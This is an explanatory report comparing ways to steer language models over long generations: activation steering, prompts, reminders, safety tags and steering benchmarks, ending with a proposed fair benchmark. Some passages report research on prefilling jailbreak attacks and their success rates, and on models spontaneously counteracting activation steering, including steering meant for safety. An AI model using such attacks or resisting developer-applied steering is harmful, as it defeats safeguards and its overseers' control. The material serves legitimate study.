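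The tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with three goals: less toxicity, more fear and more sadness. When steering the fewest tokens, CLABS changed the text two to three times as much as random steering did. For fear and sadness, using it to steer about half the tokens achieved 89–92% of the effect of steering them all. It also damaged the text less than random steering. In the toxicity test on ordinary requests, perplexity with about half the tokens steered was 23.9 for CLABS and 30.2 for random steering, compared with 23.0 for no steering.

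Most of this gain comes from choosing which tokens to steer rather than from the running average. A simpler method that steered the least aligned tokens, with no memory of earlier ones, also did well. In a separate toxicity test with half the tokens steered, the full controller reduced toxicity by 0.24, a version without the running average by 0.21, and a version that ignored the signal by 0.12. Each figure had a standard deviation of about 0.02 over three runs, so the running average adds little, if any, benefit.

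None of this tests drift over a long text. The outputs had at most 256 tokens, and the controller's memory covers only a phrase. A smaller $\beta$ would lengthen that memory but make the controller slower to react. The controller's signal is also measured along the same direction as the edit, so if the text became less formal while that measurement stayed high, the controller would do nothing. A drift test would still need a separate check of the text itself.

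### What the stability theorem covers

A program that reacts to its own effects can overcorrect, swinging between too much steering and too little. Eshraghi and colleagues worked out when CLABS avoids this, using a simplified model of how the signal changes:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \phi\,\hat s_t + (1-\phi)\,b + g\,m_t + \eta_t.$$

Here $\phi$ is how much of the signal carries over to the next token, $b$ is where it settles without steering, and $g$ is the effect of one edit. The value $m_t$ is 1 if the program steers and 0 if it doesn't, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The controller is stable in this model if

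$$0 \le \phi - g\kappa_p < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\beta)(1+\phi-g\kappa_p)}{\beta}.$$

The average error then settles at

$$e_{\text{ss}} = \frac{(1-\phi)(s^*-b)-g\,p_0}{1-\phi+g(\kappa_p+\kappa_i)}.$$

Stronger feedback reduces the error by increasing the denominator, but generally doesn't remove it. If $\phi = 0.5$ and $g = 0.4$, for example, the settings used in the experiments would roughly halve the error that remains without feedback. So even a stable controller can leave the model permanently short of its target.

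The theorem assumes that an edit has the same average effect everywhere in the text, which may not be true late in a long text. It also applies only while the probability stays strictly between 0 and 1, which is doubtful under the experimental settings. With $\kappa_p = 1$, a change of one standard deviation in the signal moves the probability by 1. If the signal followed a normal distribution and the budget were one half, the formula would reach 0 or 1 at roughly 60% of tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues present the result as a guarantee for the simplified model only, and it covers the internal signal, not the quality or style of the text.

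### When to repeat a reminder

Developers without access to a model's activations can intervene with text instead. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared reminders on a fixed schedule with reminders triggered by drift. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, 14 of them written by the student. After every four messages, four AI judges scored the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

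The fixed reminders came after messages 8, 16 and 24. The triggered ones came whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting value in that conversation. Some reminders repeated the whole description of the student, and others were two general sentences about staying in character. In one triggered version, another model looked at which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote a specific instruction. The table shows how much each method slowed the decline after message 8 and what the final score was. All groups started with scores of about 26 to 28.

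| Reminder | Timing | Decline slowed by | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Full description | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full description | Triggered | 38% | 12.9 |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two general sentences | Triggered | 27% | 10.6 |
| Specific instruction | Triggered | 87% | 18.9 |

Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no clear overall advantage, even though the triggered versions of the first two reminders usually intervened four or five times instead of three. Leins and colleagues point out that a triggered reminder can come only after the character has slipped. CLABS did benefit from well-timed edits, but it could react within a token, while these judges scored four messages at a time.

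The reminder's content mattered much more. The 87% figure probably overstates the benefit, though, because the specific instructions drew on the same symptom ratings that later measured success, and so in effect told the model which test items to work on. Evaluation with different judges and questions would show whether the character as a whole had become more consistent.

Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. With a fixed schedule, the score held roughly steady over the intervals with a reminder and fell by about 5 points over those without one. ContextEcho's anchor, which remained in the context, kept its main effect for about 100 messages, so leaving the reminders in place might have helped here too.

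### Safety tags throughout the text

A model can also be trained to check its own text as it writes. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split pretraining documents into short segments (for example, up to 100 words) and used a small classifier to judge each one. They inserted the verdict after each segment, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. They put an end-of-text token after each unsafe verdict, so the model also learned to stop there. Later training on conversations used the same kind of tags.

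Unlike the "good" and "bad" tokens of Korbak and colleagues, which come before a sentence and condition it, these safety tags come afterwards and record the model's judgment of what it has just written. The model checks its own output this way at regular intervals, however long the text gets.

The most relevant test for drift is the prefilling attack, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is", and the model continues it. An ordinary safety-trained model often continues in the same harmful direction, but a model trained with tags can still detect the harm at the next tag. In a small artificial world of medical facts, where the researchers controlled all the training text, these attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time when harmful passages were removed from that text, and 7.6% of the time when tags were also added to the filtered text.

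In the main experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the tags caught 91% of unsafe responses when the model began learning to write them in pretraining, compared with 80% when it learned only afterward. Starting in pretraining also made the model less likely to stop writing tags under attack. But further training could still remove the protection. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time. The rate was 7% if the developer mixed in some safety data and made every answer begin with a tag.

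porby's self-correcting token would have to do more. It was meant to make the model review everything since the last reminder and repair any errors, whereas an "Unsafe" tag simply ends the text. Stopping is a reasonable response to instructions for a weapon, but not to one chatty sentence in a formal report. Li and colleagues describe earlier methods that come closer, in which the model writes a reset token and starts again, or goes back to the last safe point. The specific instructions in the persona study are similar to porby's reminder in another way, since they identify what has gone wrong before asking for a change. A trained token that combined regular checks with repairs would need examples of lapses followed by good corrections, and none of these studies trained one for style.

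### When the model corrects the steering

Some models correct themselves without special training, which can counteract steering that the developer intended. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while a constant edit pushed them towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the edit pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the edit was still active.

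This kind of recovery, which they call endogenous steering resistance, happened in 3.8% of Llama 3.3 70B's steered answers and in under 1% for four smaller models. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The count includes only answers in which the model openly started again and improved, so the true rate would be higher if the model also recovered less openly. The rate also depends on steering strength, because a weak edit gives the model nothing to correct and a very strong one leaves it unable to write a coherent correction.

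The steered model seems to detect that it has gone off topic mainly by reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself at least as readily as the steered model, and much more successfully. Having relevant text to continue accounted for only about half of the steered model's improvement after a correction, so something inside the model may also have been counteracting the steering.

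Adherence can therefore drift even when the push is constant. It could fall halfway through an answer because the model had returned to the user's question, even though the edit hadn't weakened. That would be useful if an attacker had tampered with the activations to make the model misbehave, but harmful if a developer were using the edit to keep the model safe, because the model can't distinguish helpful edits from harmful ones. The model may resist a push towards formality less than one towards body positions, since a formal answer can still address the question well.

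Prompts can strengthen the resistance. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of answers with a successful recovery rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. A developer who combines such an instruction with activation steering may therefore make the steering less reliable. VERS could have the opposite effect, because it suppresses paragraphs that begin with words like "Wait", and many of these recoveries start that way.

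## Which steering techniques have come out ahead in benchmarks?

Prompting has come out ahead in most of the large comparisons. It did best overall in two benchmarks, AxBench and SteerEval. In a third, SteerScope, no form of activation steering had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage. But some newer kinds of activation steering now beat prompting on AxBench's score. All three benchmarks rate each answer as a whole, and none includes a trained conditioning token.

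### AxBench

Most earlier tests of activation steering covered a few methods and a narrow set of behaviours. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen techniques on hundreds of concepts, using two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from the short descriptions attached to sparse autoencoder features, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and some concerned code or mathematics.

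The training set for each concept had 72 answers that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and 72 ordinary answers. Fine-tuning and most forms of activation steering learned from these examples. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, telling the steered model to include the concept even if it seemed out of place. The steered model then answered ten everyday requests per concept. Where a technique had an adjustable strength, half of the requests were used to choose the best setting and the other half to score it.

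GPT-4o mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it incorporated the concept ($C$), whether it related to the request ($I$), and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}},$$

which counts as zero if any of the ratings is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give $3/(0.5+1+0.5)$, or 1.5, compared with 1.67 for an ordinary average. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question scores zero, and so does a good answer that never mentions the bridge. This prevents a technique from winning by forcing the concept in at any cost, but it also means that the score alone doesn't show whether steering did nothing or wrecked the text.

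The table gives the average scores that *Steer Like the LLM* lists for the concepts from layer 20 of each model. DiffMean is the common method of steering with a difference between average activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, steers with a trained direction. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Technique | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
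|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| DiffMean | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Across all the layers they tested, Wu and colleagues rank prompting first and fine-tuning second, with ReFT-r1 the only activation method that came close. On the larger model in this table, though, ReFT-r1 did slightly better than LoRA. Prompting also improved much more than LoRA on the larger model, probably because that model was better at following instructions.

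The winning scores are low in absolute terms. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for ratings of 1, 1 and 1, so an average below 1 means that at least a certain share of answers scored zero. On the 2B model, at least 27% of the prompted answers and at least 82% of the DiffMean answers must have scored zero.

DiffMean did much better on AxBench's other task, recognizing a concept in existing text, where it was among the best methods. So a direction that identifies a concept well can still be poor at producing it. This matters for porby's idea of using one labeller for training and checking, because a good checker may not provide a good way to steer. The benchmark has to test checking and steering separately.

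Rankings also depend on how much care goes into each technique. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and describe the features of sparse autoencoders, which had previously done badly. The autoencoders improved greatly and came close to AxBench's LoRA score, but LoRA was well behind prompting, so the top ranking doesn't change.

The judge is a weaker point. Wu and colleagues had five people rate 30 answers each, and the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs. The correlation among the people was 0.57, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, but neither correlation is high. Averaging over thousands of answers removes random errors, but not any bias the judge has towards one technique's style.

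### Broad requests and exact wording

AxBench mixes very general concepts with very specific ones, which could hide differences between techniques. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, which tests general and specific concepts separately. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest level might require a model to sound enthusiastic, the middle level to do so in a particular manner, such as with celebratory emphasis, and the finest level to use an exact expression, such as "hooray".

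Each level of each domain has eight concepts, with 70 training questions and 30 test questions per concept. The researchers handled the baseline problem well by rewriting the questions so that a model wouldn't show the concept without steering. For pride, for example, they replaced a question about how someone had achieved success with one about who had helped, which a model would typically answer with gratitude.

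The comparison covered prompts with and without three examples, and three activation methods: DiffMean, PCA (which uses the main direction of variation in the activations) and RePS (which trains a vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers). GPT-4.1 mini rated concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table shows the scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains.

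| Technique | Broad property | Manner | Exact wording | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 | 1.11 |

Prompting's overall lead comes mostly from the finest level. For broad properties, DiffMean and RePS matched prompting and sometimes beat it. On broad language features, such as using more repetition, DiffMean scored 2.98 and the better prompt scored 2.72. RePS also had the top score for expressing a personality trait in a particular manner, 3.48 against 3.27. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the prompt with examples scored best in every domain and at every level.

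The collapse at the finest level makes sense because an average over whole answers mainly captures what many of their tokens share, and a single "hooray" barely changes it. Steering then applies this vector at every token, although the model only needs to write one word in one place. When Xu and colleagues searched for the best DiffMean strength at this level, they usually ended up with the lowest value they used for any concept, and the resulting text was about as relevant and fluent as unsteered text. Stronger steering often damaged the answers without producing the required words.

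A prompt has an advantage here because it can include the word itself. A model also needs only one "hooray" anywhere in the answer to pass, which takes much less persistence than a condition such as "write formally". The broad level is more relevant for predicting how well a model would keep to a tone or style, and the best techniques were roughly tied at that level.

The activation methods were less effective at changing how a model reasons than at changing other properties, but prompts were not. An additional domain covered reasoning patterns, such as drawing conclusions strictly from stated premises. For broad properties in this domain, prompts scored 3.08 without examples and 3.60 with them on Gemma-2-9B. RePS scored 2.69 and DiffMean 2.04, both well below their averages for broad properties in the other three domains.

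SteerEval's judge matched human ratings much more closely than AxBench's did. Over 432 answers, its concept ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.95 for exact wording and 0.83 for broad properties, so the judge was least reliable on broad properties, which matter most for drift.

### Counting the side effects

A steered model can write relevant, fluent answers and still become worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak. AxBench's three ratings would miss this. SteerScope, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measures it directly. They compared 23 techniques on the same two Gemma models, with 15 measures in total. One is the AxBench-style concept rating, and eleven cover side effects:

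- relevance to the request, fluency, and following precise instructions
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and truthfulness
- two measures of social bias
- the success rate of harmful requests and the refusal rate for harmless ones

The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a technique needs, and how much its results depend on which examples are used.

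For most adjustable techniques, the researchers tried 14 strengths and plotted the concept rating against the average side effect at each one. If $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on side-effect test $j$ at steering strength $\alpha$, with higher scores better, and $s_j$ is the width of that test's scale, the average side effect is

$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0)-x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}.$$

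A value of 0.10 means that the eleven scores fell by an average of 10% of their scales. Comparing whole curves is fairer than comparing single settings, because a technique can look effective or safe depending on the steering strength the tester chooses.

On both models, no activation method had a higher concept rating than prompting without a larger average side effect. A-PSR, a method that imitates prompting, raised the concept rating on the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average side effect of 0.12. Stronger steering usually brought more side effects. Methods that learned their edits through training tended to have smaller side effects for the same steering effect than those that calculated them from average activations.

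A-PSR had more effect than prompting but also more side effects, so the choice between them depends on how much damage a user will accept and which side effects matter. Yang and colleagues recalculated the comparison with a million random sets of weights for the eleven tests. When the weights were drawn evenly from all possibilities, some other technique beat prompting on both effect and side effects less than 0.2% of the time. When most of the weight fell on a few tests, this happened in about 11% of cases on the 2B model and 8% on the 9B model. A developer who cares only about jailbreaks and fluency, for example, might therefore prefer a different technique.

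SteerScope's language experiment shows the trade-off more concretely. It tested each technique at one strength, using 50 concepts on the 2B model, and compared English requests with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The first three columns below show changes on the 0-to-2 scales for English, and the last shows the share of the overall benefit that remained in the other languages. HyperSteer and FLAS both use an extra network to turn a written description of the concept into an activation edit.

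| Technique | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Benefit kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |

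The two prompts differ almost as much as some of the other techniques do. The fixed prompt inserted the concept's name into a standard sentence, while a language model wrote the other one for the specific concept. The model-written prompt produced more of the concept and lost about a third as much relevance. A benchmark's single score for "prompting" therefore depends partly on how good its prompts were.

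Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this task, because a recipe answer that has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge will be less relevant than one that doesn't. Formality and politeness don't conflict with the request in this way, so steering toward them could have smaller side effects. But lost relevance contributes only about 0.02 to A-PSR's average side effect of 0.11 on the 2B model, so the rest must come from the other tests.

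### Activation steering that imitates a prompt

The best argument for activation steering is that its strength can be adjusted continuously. A prompt can ask for slightly more enthusiasm, but it has no multiplier to adjust, and SteerScope includes only one setting for prompting. *Persona Dosing* used this adjustability to match steering strengths to requested trait scores.

The quality of the edits has also improved. *Steer Like the LLM* started from the observation that a prompt affects some tokens more than others. It compared a model's activations on the same answer with and without the steering prompt. For flattery, the activations differed most at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become more or less flattering, and hardly at all on other tokens. Ordinary activation steering imitates this poorly because it adds the same vector at every token.

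Their replacement, PSR (short for "prompt steering replacement"), computes a separate strength for each token:

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\,\lambda(h_t)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h_t) = \max(0,\; w\cdot h_t + b).$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation before the edit, $z$ is the steering direction, and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. Training sets $z$, $w$ and $b$ so that the edited activations resemble those the prompt would have produced. When the term in brackets is negative, the activation for that token stays unchanged. S-PSR applies the edit in one layer and A-PSR in all of them. In some experiments, the researchers trained only on answers where the prompt had worked and the text was coherent, so that PSR could outperform the prompt it was trained to imitate.

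On AxBench, the best version of A-PSR scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Its lead was much smaller on the larger model, 0.045 points instead of 0.140. HyperSteer also beat prompting, but only by 0.011 and 0.016. A-PSR's advantage came from expressing the concept more strongly, and on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant. SteerScope later found the same tradeoff. The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because the stronger effect raises A-PSR's AxBench score enough to put it first, while SteerScope reports the extra effect and the damage separately.

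A second test steered three models towards being evil, flattering or inclined to make things up. At the same coherence as prompting, A-PSR made two Llama models express the traits slightly more than prompting did (92.5 against 91.5 and 96.4 against 95.7, out of 100) and Qwen2.5-7B much more (83.9 against 71.6). But a constant vector trained in the same way and added in every layer did about as well on Qwen and better on the smaller Llama. So varying the strength from token to token helped most when only one layer was edited.

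Precise formatting instructions were harder for PSR, as SteerEval's results would suggest. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them with prompting and 71.9% with the best version of PSR. The comparison was somewhat unfair to PSR, because some instructions included a number, such as how many sections to write, that the edit couldn't take as input. Without those instructions, one version of A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

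### Using both at once

A developer can combine a prompt with an activation edit. *Steer Like the LLM* compared each technique alone with the two together on the same formatting test. A program checked whether the answers followed the instructions, and an AI judge scored their coherence from 0 to 100. These are the results for S-PSR trained to make successful answers more likely.

| Model | Prompt only | S-PSR only | Both | Coherence, prompt only | Coherence, both |
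|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

With both the prompt and the edit, the models followed 7 to 24 percentage points more of the instructions than with the prompt alone. Coherence barely fell on Gemma-2-9B but dropped six points on Mistral-7B. The two methods may work well together because a prompt can supply details such as the number of sections, while the edit can reinforce the general behaviour. A repeated edit might also compensate if the prompt loses influence over a long text, but this experiment didn't test that.

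### More than one property

These benchmarks mostly test steering toward one property at a time, whereas porby wanted a set of controls that work independently. Xu and colleagues note that SteerEval doesn't cover combinations of concepts. The catalogue that accompanies SteerScope includes ORBIT, a 2026 method that steers several attributes at once by rotating activations, but ORBIT isn't one of the 23 techniques in the comparison.

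The side-effect results give some indication of how independently different concepts could be steered. At low strengths, some vectors improved scores on tests unrelated to their concept. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of the edit, the improvements disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests that not just any small disturbance would have helped. More likely, the model represents the concept and the other ability in overlapping ways, so changing one changes the other. SteeringSafety, another 2026 benchmark, focuses on this problem, which it calls entanglement, across nine areas of safety.

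A test of porby's dials would need to measure the same overlap between the requested properties. A vector for formality might also raise verbosity, and adding a second vector to reduce verbosity could make the text less formal. The single-property rankings don't show which technique would handle such a conflict best. SteerScope's average is also a poor guide, because an improvement on one test can cancel out damage on another.

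### From short answers to long ones

The outputs behind these rankings are much shorter than the texts in which drift becomes a concern. SteerScope stops each answer after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, when it rates concept, relevance and fluency. AxBench describes its task as long-form generation, but its judging instructions, which SteerScope adopted, call each answer a "sentence fragment" and tell the judge to ignore whether it is complete. The SteerEval paper gives no token limit and says only that its remaining settings follow AxBench and RePS. Its vectors were trained on example answers meant to be under 100 tokens.

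SteerScope allows 1,024 tokens for its mathematics and instruction-following tests, but these measure whether a steered model can still solve a problem or follow a different instruction, not whether the requested concept is still present at the end. Its jailbreak tests stop at 150 tokens. Its tests of knowledge, truthfulness, bias and language understanding compare the probabilities of the possible answers, so the model writes no text and these four tests can't detect any damage that builds up as a model processes more of its own steered writing.

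A ranking based on short answers shows which technique starts best, but the ranking at 5,000 tokens also depends on how fast each one declines. Suppose a prompt starts with 90% adherence and loses 5 percentage points every 1,000 tokens, while an activation edit stays at 80%. The prompt scores higher at 128 tokens, the two are level at 2,000, and the edit leads 80% to 65% at 5,000.

The evidence on drift gives some reason to expect such a reversal. Written instructions often lose influence in long conversations, while the edit in *VERS* worked as well in the fiftieth paragraph as in the first. But editing every token, as many of the activation methods in these benchmarks do, can also make text repetitive. Over several thousand tokens, an activation method could therefore keep its effect and still fall further behind because the writing gets worse.

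PSR would be particularly interesting to test on long outputs. It is trained on short texts, where the prompt is still close, and the strength of its edit depends on the current activation rather than on the distance from a prompt. It might therefore keep steering as strongly as a recent prompt would, even after the real prompt's effect had weakened. Or the activations late in a long text might differ so much from those in training that PSR would apply the wrong strength. Comparing PSR with the prompt it imitates, over the same long outputs, would help show which of these happens.

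The results are also uncertain because all the models in these three benchmarks are from 2024 and have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. In AxBench, prompting did better on the 9B model than on the 2B model, which suggests that it may have benefited further as models improved. But a comparison of two sizes from one family is weak evidence about frontier models.

The fine-tuned models are the closest benchmark entries to conditioning tokens, but they are only loosely comparable. AxBench and SteerScope trained a separate LoRA for each concept on 72 examples. A model with conditioning tokens learns many conditions together, often from far more text, and has to tell them apart by their labels. LoRA's score could easily understate what training with conditioning tokens achieves, or overstate how well one model could handle hundreds of conditions. SteerLM compared trained labels with RLHF but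 didn't test activation steering, so no ranking yet includes all the main techniques.

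## How could steering techniques be compared fairly over long generations?

A fair comparison would start every technique from the same model and the same labelled data, put equal effort into tuning each one, and score long outputs window by window. No existing benchmark does all of this. The protocol described here is a proposal, and its sizes and settings are illustrative.

### Nine set-ups from one starting model

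The starting model should be a pretrained model with one round of supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and long documents, but no RLHF. Most open chat models have already had RLHF or something similar, so training a conditioning token into one of them would mix the two techniques that porby wanted to compare.

The labelled data could be 20,000 texts with ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and formality. A program would also record whether each text writes every number in words, with no digits. Some texts need to be as long as the longest test outputs, so that an unfamiliar length can't explain a failure late in an output.

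| Set-up | Use of the labelled data | During generation |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | Only the request |
| Token once | Train on all the texts, with their labels as tokens | Token at the start |
| Token repeated | Same, with the tokens repeated through half of the texts | Token every 500 tokens |
| Prompt | Choose the best wording | Instruction at the start |
| Prompt with reminders | Choose the wording and timing | Instruction at the start, then short reminders |
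| Fine-tuning | Train on the texts that score well | Only the request |
| RLHF | Train a reward model on the scores, then optimise against it | Only the request |
| Activation steering throughout | Compute a vector from high- and low-scoring texts | Add the vector at every token |
| Activation steering at the start | Same vector | Add it to the last prompt token and the next five |

Training on the labelled texts may teach a model about formality whether or not the labels are special tokens, and the prompted model gets none of that training. Another copy of the model should therefore be trained on the same texts with the labels written as ordinary instructions. Castillo and colleagues compared two copies of Pythia this way and found no clear advantage for the special tokens.

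The program would remove repeated tokens and reminders before anyone scored the text. Some runs should also include irrelevant reminders, because in *ContextEcho* an unrelated interruption restored a little of the model's usual manner.

Steering techniques also differ in how much memory and computation they need. One model with conditioning tokens can serve every condition, while fine-tuning and RLHF need a new model, or at least a new set of added weights, for each. A 50-token reminder every 500 tokens adds 10% to the text the model must process. *On representation steering*, a blog post on activation methods, argues that such methods need to compete with prompting and light fine-tuning on memory and computation as well as on performance. The benchmark should report memory and computation alongside adherence rather than combine them all into one score.

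### Three conditions and four lengths

*What Can We Actually Steer?* reviews evidence that the success of activation steering varies dramatically from one behaviour to another, so testing only one condition could easily produce a misleading ranking. Helpfulness, formality and the number rule test steering in different ways. Formal sentences make later sentences more likely to be formal. Helpfulness depends on the request, so the checker has to see the request and some of the earlier text. The number rule can be checked without judgment, and because a single digit breaks it, it also gives a time to first violation. The prompts for it should call for dates and quantities, since a model could otherwise pass just because it had no need to write a number.

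Each prompt would ask for an article, report or story of 500, 2,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, which is 1, 4, 16 or 32 windows of 500 tokens. The tester should request each length separately and draw a separate adherence curve for each. With 200 prompts, four lengths, three conditions and nine set-ups, the test would produce 21,600 outputs and about 143 million tokens. Requests for informal text, which would show whether the model is only drifting towards its default, would add to that.

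### Choices that can reverse a ranking

Steering strength alone can change which technique wins, so a benchmark that reports only one setting can miss a reversal. *Steer Like the LLM* compared two constant steering vectors on Qwen2.5-7B, one calculated from average activations and one learned by training. At strengths that gave both a coherence score of 80 out of 100, the calculated vector made the model express the requested traits more strongly, scoring 74.8 against 69.5. At the gentler strengths needed to match the coherence of prompting, the calculated vector scored lower, 34.8 against 51.8.

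The ranking can also depend on whether each condition gets its own steering strength. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the PCA method had a much worse average trade-off between emotion and text quality than the common difference-of-averages vector, but it scored higher in the paper's main table. PCA's best strength varied more across the seven emotions, so it gained more from choosing a strength for each one. The table is therefore more relevant to a developer who can tune every condition separately, while the average trade-off curve is more relevant to one who needs a single setting.

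The steering strength must not be chosen on the test prompts, because selecting the best test score favors techniques with more settings to try. Suppose a technique has 14 equally good settings, and each measured score has an independent random error of 2 points. The best of the 14 will look about 3.4 points better than it is, while the score of a technique with only one setting isn't inflated this way. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method on the evaluation set, and they acknowledge that this may make the results slightly optimistic. The effect is probably small with their 5,000 answers per strength, but it would be much larger in a drift study with only 200 outputs.

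Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared methods more carefully. They applied every method at the same layer, chose each method's strength on a validation set and reported results on a separate test set. But they tried multipliers from 0.5 to 3 for every method, and the methods produce vectors of different lengths, so the search may still have been uneven. On questions about refusing requests, the desired answer had an average probability of 87.5% with the difference-of-averages vector and 79.2% with a vector from a trained classifier.

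Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *FaithSteer-BENCH* on a Llama 2 chat model of the same size. They tried multipliers up to 24 for the classifier vector and chose 20. This time the two methods tied at 77%. The wider search may explain the different result, but the studies may also have scaled their vectors differently. A safer rule is to keep raising each technique's strength until adherence peaks or the text breaks down.

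Prompts should be tuned as carefully as steering vectors. Given the gap between SteerScope's two prompts, comparing a carefully tuned vector with an untuned prompt proves little. If the tester tries 20 strengths for activation steering, they should also try 20 wordings of the prompt, and different wordings and intervals for the reminders.

Even with the same labels, RLHF can use many times more computing power than fine-tuning because it generates new responses as it trains. No single training budget is fair to every technique, so the tester could train every technique that needs training twice, once with the same amount of computing power and once until its score on the development prompts stops improving. If the ranking changes between the two runs, the report should say that it depends on computing power.

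However well the techniques are tuned, ranking them requires choosing how much weight to give each side effect. Suppose one technique loses 10 points in mathematics and none in resistance to jailbreaks, while another loses none in mathematics and 8 in resistance. With equal weights, the average losses are 5 and 4, so the second looks better. If resistance to jailbreaks gets three quarters of the weight, the losses become 2.5 and 6, and the first looks better. The benchmark should report every side effect separately, and anyone who wants a single ranking should fix the weights before seeing the results.

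### Matching techniques at equal ability

A trade-off curve avoids picking one strength by plotting adherence against retained ability at many strengths. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), which found severe losses of coherence and accuracy from one form of activation steering, calls for such curves because weaker steering might keep the intended behaviour at a lower cost. If $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on ability test $j$ at strength $\alpha$, after subtracting what guessing would earn, retained ability over $m$ tests is

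$$R(\alpha) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{x_j(\alpha)}{x_j(0)}.$$

If one technique's curve is higher everywhere, that technique is clearly better. If the curves cross, the tester can compare the techniques at a chosen level of ability, such as 95% of the unsteered model's.

*Steer Like the LLM* uses a binary search to find the steering strength that keeps a target share of the model's ability, then interpolates between the closest results above and below the target. Suppose strength 2 keeps 96% of the model's ability and strength 3 keeps 92%. The estimated strength for 95% is 2.25. In a drift test, it would be better to generate the long outputs at 2.25 than to interpolate between the adherence scores at 2 and 3, since adherence late in a text may not change smoothly with strength.

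This works only if each technique has something to adjust. Activation steering has its multiplier. RLHF has the penalty for diverging from the original model, and a tester can scale down the weight changes made by fine-tuning. A token or prompt has no built-in multiplier, but the program can create one by running the model with and without the condition at every step. If $\ell_c$ and $\ell_0$ are the scores the model gives a possible next token in the two cases, the program samples using

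$$\ell_\gamma = \ell_0 + \gamma(\ell_c - \ell_0).$$

In classifier-free guidance, setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and a higher value exaggerates the difference the condition makes. This technique roughly doubles the computing needed to generate text. If a plain prompt keeps 99% of the model's ability, the tester should compare the other techniques at settings that also keep 99%, as *Steer Like the LLM* did when it matched them to the prompt's coherence.

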